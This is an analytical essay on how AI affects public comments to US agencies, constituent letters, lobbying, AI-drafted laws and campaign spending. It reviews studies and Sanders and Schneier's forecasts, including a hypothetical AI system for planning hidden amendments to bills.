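Apart from a few early examples, each opening phrase appeared between 145 and 150 times, which is strong evidence of automation. Software working through a list in turn would explain such similar counts better than rolling dice, Assigned Media's comparison, because dice would typically give counts about 12 either side of the average. Neither method requires a language model. Assigned Media acknowledges that real supporters might have used a comment generator that a campaign sent them, so the pattern does not prove that anyone stole the names.

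### Do bad comments swamp agencies?

For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. Their total is more than twice Marcum and Paine's because it includes 30.6 million comments to the FCC, which runs its own comment system. They put the 2017 net neutrality docket alone at 25 million. Without the FCC, their total is 11.7 million, which is lower than Marcum and Paine's because it covers fewer agencies and only about a decade.

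Spangher and colleagues conclude that the record does not support scholars' long-standing worry that low-quality comments swamp agencies. They used language models to extract the claims in each comment and match them to provisions of the proposed rule. About 30% of all comments, and nearly 10% of those from individuals, contained specialised knowledge, such as a legal citation or a technical objection to a provision.

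Spangher and colleagues calculated these percentages after grouping near-identical comments and analysing a representative from each group, so a form letter with 10,000 copies could count once. This is a sensible way to learn what arguments an agency received, and it resembles what agencies do themselves. However, it removes most of the volume that people mean by a flood of comments. The study is good evidence that substantive comments remain common among the distinct ones, but it pools the years before and after ChatGPT and does not estimate how many comments AI wrote.

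It also found that, among comments matched to provisions that an agency changed or added, 11% to 26% had some of their wording adopted in the final rule. Mass campaigns seem to have less effect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found they had little measurable influence on final rules. More AI-written copies of the same argument would therefore add work for staff without necessarily changing a rule.

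### Whose views the models repeat

Spangher and colleagues also gave five language models the proposed rules from 558 dockets, asked how each rule should change, and compared the answers with what people had written. With the basic prompt, only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a claim by a human commenter. Match rates for style and framing were much higher, at 65% to 82%.

To measure which groups a model agreed with, they looked at cases where the model and a human commenter had addressed the same point. A group's agreement score is the number of cases where the two agreed, divided by the number where they either agreed or disagreed. Most models agreed most with government bodies, at up to 68%, and least with labour unions, at as little as 26%. Other human commenters also agreed with unions less than with most groups, but the models agreed with them even less.

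The models rarely opposed a proposal outright. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, did so in 5% of its claims, compared with 30% of human claims. Personal experience was the basis for 0.8% of its arguments and 5.8% of people's. About three-quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. Telling a model to write as a union member changed its position much more than its arguments. Giving GPT-5 facts from other comments helped more, which suggests that it lacked information about what such people care about.

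The newest model in the test dates from August 2025, so later ones may do better. The test also has limited relevance to astroturfing, because a campaign would tell the model which side to take. It matters more for someone who asks a chatbot what to say about a rule. That person may get a fluent comment that proposes modest procedural changes but omits their reason for writing, such as an injury at work.

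### Letters to lawmakers

The best-known experiment on AI-written constituent letters took place in 2020, before ChatGPT. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 32,000 emails, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. The reply rate for GPT-3's emails was lower by under two percentage points. The large sample makes this good evidence that offices would treat AI letters much like human ones. However, a reply does not mean that the letter influenced anyone, and the experiment can't show how many such letters campaigns send.

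By February 2026, in *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, Sanders and Schneier were stating as fact that "lawmakers are inundated with AI-generated constituent comments." Their list of affected institutions also included courts, newspapers and academic journals. They cited a fiction magazine, Clarkesworld, that stopped taking submissions in 2023, but gave no figure or example for lawmakers.

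The sentence makes one claim about volume and another about authorship. Neblo's 2025 testimony to Congress supports the first, since he said that messages regularly overwhelm offices, but he did not attribute the overload to AI. The North Carolina emails don't support the second, since nobody has shown that a model wrote them. "Inundated" is therefore a plausible guess, which an office could test by asking a sample of recent correspondents whether they wrote their letters and whether they used AI.

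### Real people using AI

As in 2023, Sanders and Schneier welcome AI that helps real people write to officials and object to lobbyists using it to invent citizens, though both uses give officials more to read.

Objector, a British service, sells this kind of help. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that the service charged £45 to scan a planning application, rank the possible grounds for objection and write a letter to the council. A couple in Kent created it after spending hundreds of hours opposing a development near their home. Its customers are real people with real objections, so checking their identities would not reduce the number of letters. A planning officer would still have to deal with every valid point.

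It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to the rise in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau received about 3.2 million complaints in 2024, nearly twice as many as in 2023. Researchers at Stanford led by Weixin Liang estimated that, by late 2024, about 18% of the complaint text they studied was written with help from AI. If that share held for all of the year's complaints, AI would have helped write about 600,000 of them, well short of the increase of roughly 1.5 million, and people would have filed some of those without AI. Most of the year's complaints were about credit reports, and credit repair companies encourage people to file such complaints.

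Wider access to language models may not make influence more equal. Arsenault and Kreps (2026) point out in *Whose voice counts?* that these models could help ordinary people understand dense rules and write useful comments, but that organisations already skilled at commenting may be better placed to exploit the models.

### How agencies handle the volume

In January 2023, the month of the op-ed, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Will ChatGPT Break Notice and Comment for Regulations?* argued that the safeguards on Regulations.gov were sufficient even if ChatGPT supplied a virtually unlimited number of comments. One of those safeguards, reCAPTCHA, is meant to confirm that a human is submitting the comment, but it does not stop that person from pasting in AI text.

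Agencies also use software to group similar comments. The White House's *Modernizing the regulatory comment process* (2024) describes a tool that reduced 300,000 comments on one rule to 30,000 distinct ones. The tool works because most mass comments are copies. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* predicted that more varied AI comments would strain such tools and slow rulemaking. If a model had made all 300,000 comments different, the agency would have had ten times as many to examine. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) is a bill to help agencies manage mass and computer-generated comments. It revives a proposal the House passed by voice vote in May 2024.

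Spangher and colleagues count at least seven agencies that report using AI to help analyse comments. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative model to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment. In October 2025 the legal group Student Defense sued the Education Department to find out how much it relied on AI in rulemaking, including to review and answer comments.

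Sorting comments by sentiment is of limited use, since agencies may not decide by counting comments for and against. Spangher and colleagues found that their models favoured procedural points when writing comments, and they worry that a model summarising 100,000 comments would do the same. The concern is reasonable, but they did not test summarising.

The Department of Transportation also plans to draft rules with Google's Gemini, according to *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026). Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we don't even need a very good rule on XYZ". Skerry's organisation, Public Citizen, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. Agencies must give reasons for their decisions, and former officials told Bloomberg that courts might overturn rules made with AI, since it is generally impossible to tell how such a system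 reached its conclusion. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation adds that the duty to answer comments is supposed to make officials test their beliefs against criticism, which they won't do if a model writes the answers.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, is studying how agencies receive, analyse and answer public comments, and their use of contractors and AI, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026). It requested public views on 26 October 2026 (summarised in PolicyRisk's *Feds Adopt Tips to Make Bureaucracy Slightly Less Clunky*). The conference's members will consider the resulting recommendations in December 2027 or June 2028.

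## Automated lobbying and AI-written law

Much lobbying never reaches a public docket. Lobbyists meet legislators, arrange donations and give staff draft wording for bills. Sanders and Schneier expected AI to do more damage in this kind of lobbying than in the public comment system. In January 2023 they imagined a program that would work out whom to lobby, write the message, time the donations and do the same in other states. Two months later they explained how someone might build such a program.

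### Microlegislation

Their March 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, is about "microlegislation", the political scientist Amy McKay's term for small changes to proposed laws that serve narrow interests. The beneficiary of such a change can be hard to spot. A 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of schoolchildren's data appealed to privacy advocates, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

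Sanders and Schneier's system has three parts. A language model, trained further on past amendments, drafts small changes to a bill and predicts whether a reader would notice what each one does. A second program estimates how much each change would be worth to the client. A third applies the network idea from their 2021 paper and learns from past cases how a donation, a bad news story or an ally's endorsement affects votes. It might estimate the chance that a contribution of a given size would change one member's vote. The system could narrow millions of possible amendments to a few profitable ones and produce a plan for passing each, but human lobbyists would still have to supply the access and money.

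The drafting part was realistic in 2023. Sanders and Schneier acknowledged that estimating the benefit was harder, because a program has to turn legal language into figures that an economic model can use. For the strategy part, they relied on McKay's study of the positions of 866 lobbying groups and of 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that the Senate Finance Committee considered in 2009. McKay found that some lobbyists' comments became amendments, and that groups' donations to senators on the committee raised the amendments' chances.

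Sanders and Schneier conclude that computer models can predict whether an amendment will pass and how best to get it passed. The second claim is doubtful because groups may give to senators who already agree with them, in which case a model trained on that pattern could recommend donations that change nothing. The essay also assumes that the people reading bills have no AI, though a model that can hide a change in a long bill could also help an opponent find one.

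Schneier and Sanders wanted narrower bills, more time between an amendment and the vote, and a rule that lobbyists publish their requests within days of a meeting. None of these remedies depends on detecting AI text, which makes sense if human lobbyists will edit what the model produces.

### An early test with real bills

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, tested language models on two routine lobbying tasks, identifying bills that matter to a client and writing to the bills' sponsors. Schneier added a note about the study to his reprint of the op-ed on Schneier on Security, titled *AI and Political Lobbying*.

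Nay used text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI had released in November 2022, on 485 pairs of a company and a bill in Congress. For each pair, Nay gave the model the bill's title, summary and subjects, and the company's description of its business from its annual report to regulators. The model output an answer on whether the bill might be relevant to the company, an explanation and a confidence score of up to 99.

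The model was right 75.1% of the time. Always answering "not relevant" would have scored 70.9%, so the model added about 20 correct answers. Its predecessor, text-davinci-002, scored only 52.2%. The newer model's confidence ratings did separate better answers from worse ones, but they were far too high to be called relatively well calibrated, as Nay described them. The model rated its confidence above 90 on 433 of the pairs and got 79% of those right, and it got about 22 of the other 52 right.

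The model's first letter for Alkermes, a drug company, was a failure because it supported a bill that would make Medicare negotiate drug prices. Nay then told the model that the company wanted profits and little regulation, and that the letter should give broader reasons for its requests. The second letter asked that negotiators consider the cost of research, manufacturing and marketing, which is much closer to what a drug company's lobbyist would say.

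Current models would almost certainly do better at both jobs. But the model addressed every letter to the bill's sponsor, so it never had to choose whom to lobby, and Nay did not test whether the letters would persuade anyone. The study therefore supports the forecast about monitoring and drafting but doesn't test precise targeting, which the op-ed treated as the missing capability.

### The six milestones

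In *Six Ways That AI Could Change Politics* (Schneier on Security, July 2023), Sanders and Schneier proposed six milestones that would mark the arrival of AI-driven politics. They wanted each one to be meaningful, plausible and observable. They left out AI swinging an election because nobody could trace a result to it, but by the end of the essay they conceded that most of the six would also be hard to observe.

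1. A legislature or agency accepts testimony or a comment that an AI generated, under the AI's own name. Sanders and Schneier thought this "won't take long". Their nearest example was the letter from ChatGPT in The New York Times, which is not a government body. Weiss's bot got its comments onto the federal Medicaid comment website in 2019, but not as an AI, and the emails in California and North Carolina carried human names. A website that posts whatever arrives would meet the definition only trivially, since Sanders and Schneier meant that officials would treat the AI as having a legitimate point of view. California has moved the other way with SB 1159, whose definitions of "person" exclude AI.

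2. A legislature adopts a novel amendment written by AI. By mid-2023 legislators in Massachusetts and the US House had introduced AI-written bills, though Sanders and Schneier considered many such efforts "more stunt than serious". A Brazilian city went further that year by passing a whole law that ChatGPT had drafted. It was an openly proposed law, however, and the milestone was about small changes that slip through for a hidden beneficiary. Anyone who managed that would keep quiet, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

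3. AI-written political messages beat consultants' recommendations in poll testing. Campaigns already show voters several versions of a position to see which does best, so this is the easiest milestone to test. It may also be the least likely to become public, because a consultant who loses to a chatbot has no reason to announce it. The 2026 surveys of campaign professionals measure how many draft with AI, and don't compare the results with human drafts.

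4. An AI creates a party with its own platform, and the party's human candidates win elections. An artists' collective in Denmark came closest with the Synthetic Party in 2022. Its chatbot discussed politics with members on the messaging service Discord and drew on the platforms of earlier Danish parties. The party did not collect enough signatures to get on the ballot. Team Mirai, a Japanese party that promotes digital democracy, has won representation in parliament, but people founded it and people lead it.

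5. An AI earns money by itself and donates to political campaigns. The AI money in US politics so far comes from people and companies. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts to industry-aligned political groups before the 2026 midterms, from AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from executives and investors. An AI donor might be impossible to identify, since many groups that spend on elections don't have to name their human donors either.

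6. An AI achieves a coordinated policy outcome in several jurisdictions. Sanders and Schneier considered this the most meaningful of the six. They reasoned that one law can have many causes, whereas success in many places at once would make an AI's influence easier to demonstrate. But interest groups have long promoted the same model bill in many states, and a wave of similar laws would look much the same whether a person or a program had planned it. Evidence from inside the campaign would be needed to tell the difference. CiviClick's emails reached officials on both coasts, but on unrelated issues for different clients, and the company's known use of AI for targeting was to predict which members of the public would respond.

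Since direct evidence might never appear, Sanders and Schneier suggested an indirect sign: politicians' money moving in large amounts to AI-based consultancies.

### What campaigns spend on AI

Sanders and Schneier later looked for that money themselves in campaign finance disclosures. In an analysis for The Guardian on 29 September 2026, listed in Schneier on Security's *Essays* (2026), they concluded that AI is "fast becoming an essential tool of politics". According to *美國選戰擁抱 AI 工具 兩黨競總計投入千萬美元* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the analysis, 523 federal candidates and campaigns had paid AI vendors at least $17 million since 2020.

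| Vendor | What it sells | Reported spending |
|---|---|---|
| AmplifAI | Automated texting, used by Democrats | $4.7 million in the 2022 cycle, less since |
| Prompt.io | Texting | $375,000 in 2026, down from over $500,000 in 2022 |
| Daisychain | AI texting for Democrats | About $300,000 in the 2026 cycle, up from $50,000 in 2024 |
| OpenAI | General AI tools | About $50,000 since 2024, from at least 80 campaigns and committees |
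| xAI | General AI tools | About $5,000, nearly all from Republicans |

The $17 million is small for elections that cost billions of dollars, and much of it has little to do with the technology that prompted the 2023 essays. AmplifAI's receipts in the 2022 cycle equal more than a quarter of the total, and nearly all of that cycle came before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's customers paid it an average of about $600 each. Its largest customer, the Republican National Committee, spent almost $10,000, mainly on office and research tools.

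Campaigns can use AI heavily while spending little on it, because a chatbot subscription costs so little. Anchor Change, a newsletter that surveyed campaign professionals in 2026, found that 87% used AI daily or several times a week. Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* reports from the same survey that 59% drafted copy with it and 53% made advertising material, but only 23% used it to target voters. The respondents volunteered, so keen users may be overrepresented. Even so, heavy use alongside low spending suggests that the spending sign Sanders and Schneier proposed in 2023 was a poor measure of AI's spread through campaigns.

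*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck 2026) reports that spending on promoting such ads was more than 3,000 times higher than in the 2024 cycle. That puts the 2024 total at about $62,000 or less, so almost any substantial spending in 2026 would have produced a very large multiple. The $187 million paid to show the ads to voters, which would have cost money however the ads were made. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg 2026) cites a finding that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, so most viewers would not have known about the AI.

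Campaigns have a reason to be discreet about using AI, since more than 70% of Americans told Pew in September 2025 that they would think less of a candidate who used it to help write a speech. "You're just not going to see people bragging about it," one person told The New York Times, as quoted in The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step*. The Decoder's report does describe one specific use, by American Bridge 21st Century, a Democratic research group that used AI to vet about 250 Republican candidates. This is quite close to the op-ed's idea of software that studies politicians to find their weak points, although the aim was to beat them in an election, not to win their votes on a bill.

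In January 2026, Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Marketplace that campaigns had so far used generative AI to work faster rather than to persuade voters (*How U.S. political campaigns have used generative AI*, 2026).

### What lobbying firms do with it

Lobbyists disclose less than campaigns do. Federal lobbying reports list the client, the fee, the issues and the chambers or agencies a firm contacted, but not the individual officials it contacted or the software it used. A firm could use the whole system described in the March 2023 essay and file accurate reports without revealing any of it. State rules vary, and Sanders and Schneier noted in that essay that nine states did not require lobbyists to report their pay.

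Vendors of AI lobbying tools are easier to find than their users. According to Sanders and Schneier, many vendors were already marketing AI tools for analysing legislation by January 2025. The most common uses are probably tracking bills, writing first drafts and summarising hearings for clients, since these resemble the tasks in Nay's study and a general chatbot can do all of them. A sales page shows only that a product is for sale, and CiviClick's denial that AI wrote its South Coast emails shows how far marketing and actual use can diverge. Strong evidence that AI is being used to target officials would be an internal plan in which a model ranked them, or an account from a lobbyist who had followed such a plan.

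### Laws drafted with AI

Legislators have been more open than lobbyists about using AI, at least after the fact. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. ChatGPT had written the text, and the councillor who proposed the law told his colleagues only after they had voted. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, call it the first known AI-written law and doubt that disclosure before the vote would have changed the result.

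The case shows that AI-written text can become law without legislators knowing where it came from. It doesn't support the fear about lobbying, because an elected official chose the aim, ordinary residents benefited and anyone could read what the law did. Councillors also routinely vote on text written by staff or lobbyists, sometimes without knowing who wrote it.

In their 2025 essay for the legal publication Lawfare, Sanders and Schneier's main prediction is that AI will help legislators write longer, more detailed laws and so take power from the executive. They argue that demand for such laws is already rising. One study they cite measured how precisely Congress specified which officials and agencies would carry out a law. It found that significant laws enacted between 1993 and 2014 were 65% more complex under divided government than similar laws under unified government. In June 2024 the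 Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which judges had deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Congress now has more reason to put the details in the law or delegate them explicitly.

Sanders and Schneier estimate that one AI tool could help a legislative office about as much as several extra staff, at far lower cost. They also give the best argument against their own prediction. Legislators often prefer vague laws because someone else then has to make the unpopular decisions, and better drafting software does not change that preference.

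The essay implies that AI could weaken an existing lobbying advantage of well-funded groups, contrary to the 2023 forecasts. Research on state bills found that legislatures with the fewest resources borrowed the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. Lobbyists draft bills for free and get their clients' wording into law in return. That help is worth less if a part-time legislator can get a decent draft from a chatbot. Nobody appears to have measured such a change, and lobbyists would still know things a chatbot may not, such as which committee chair will block the bill.

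### Rewiring Democracy and the question of power

Schneier and Sanders gave such possibilities much more attention in their 2025 book, *Rewiring Democracy*. Their summary of the book, *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, presents two opposing tendencies: elites will use AI to concentrate power, and organisers will use it to distribute power. The op-ed had mentioned the second in a short passage near the end.

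Schneier and Sanders illustrate the concentration of power with an example from inside government. Ohio has spent years using AI to revise its administrative code and remove millions of outdated or redundant words. They point out that the same method could remove every rule that burdens business. An executive who automates an agency can also change its behaviour by editing a model's instructions, which is far easier than persuading thousands of civil servants.

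Some challengers with little money have also used AI. Glenn Cook in Georgia and Shamaine Daniels in Pennsylvania, who ran against incumbents for Congress in 2024, used it for personalised robocalls, frequent blog posts and podcasts in the candidate's voice. A candidate for governor of Tokyo used an avatar to answer more than 8,000 questions from voters. AI can help small campaigns do more work, but these examples don't show that it won anyone votes. Better-funded opponents can also buy the same tools.

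Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that the hopeful uses of AI are rare in the United States. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) calls it surprising that so few candidates and parties use AI to collect and learn from voters' opinions. In *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) find no candidate who has made AI central to a campaign, as Barack Obama did with social media in 2008. In August 2026 they were still citing examples from Japan and Scotland of politicians using AI to listen to the public.

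Whether AI favours the powerful depends partly on how much access to officials and money to donate come to matter, since AI can't supply either. If AI makes good lobbying strategy nearly free, groups that could never afford a strategist gain something that rich clients already had, which narrows the gap. But once everyone has a good strategy, success depends more on access and money, which the rich still have. Sanders and Schneier put more weight on the second effect in 2023. Nay also saw both effects, and suggested that cheaper lobbying might help nonprofits and individuals, but noted that donations arguably matter more than anything a language model writes.

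The spending data fit either view. Dozens of campaigns bought the same chatbots for a few hundred dollars each, so price is hardly a barrier to using them. Larger operations cost more. A California committee backed by Uber paid Prompt.io more than $1 million in 2026, over two and a half times what federal campaigns paid it. Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the AI-generated midterm ads, but that may reflect attitudes more than wealth. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that many Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their jobs, and that the party's national committee barred staff from using ChatGPT and Claude. Democrats did not lack investment. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) reports that Higher Ground Labs, a progressive fund with a strong interest in AI, had invested $50 million since 2017, while its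 Republican-aligned counterpart, Startup Caucus, had announced a single investment of $50,000 since 2022.

The clearest case of concentrated influence involves companies that sell AI, and they used conventional political donations. Schneier and Sanders wrote in July 2026 that disputes over data centres were obscuring the larger problem of AI companies' power and political influence. The $180 million that the industry's companies, executives and investors gave before the midterms supports their concern, but it is not evidence of automated lobbying. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that the industry's political committees were changing tactics after a backlash from both parties.
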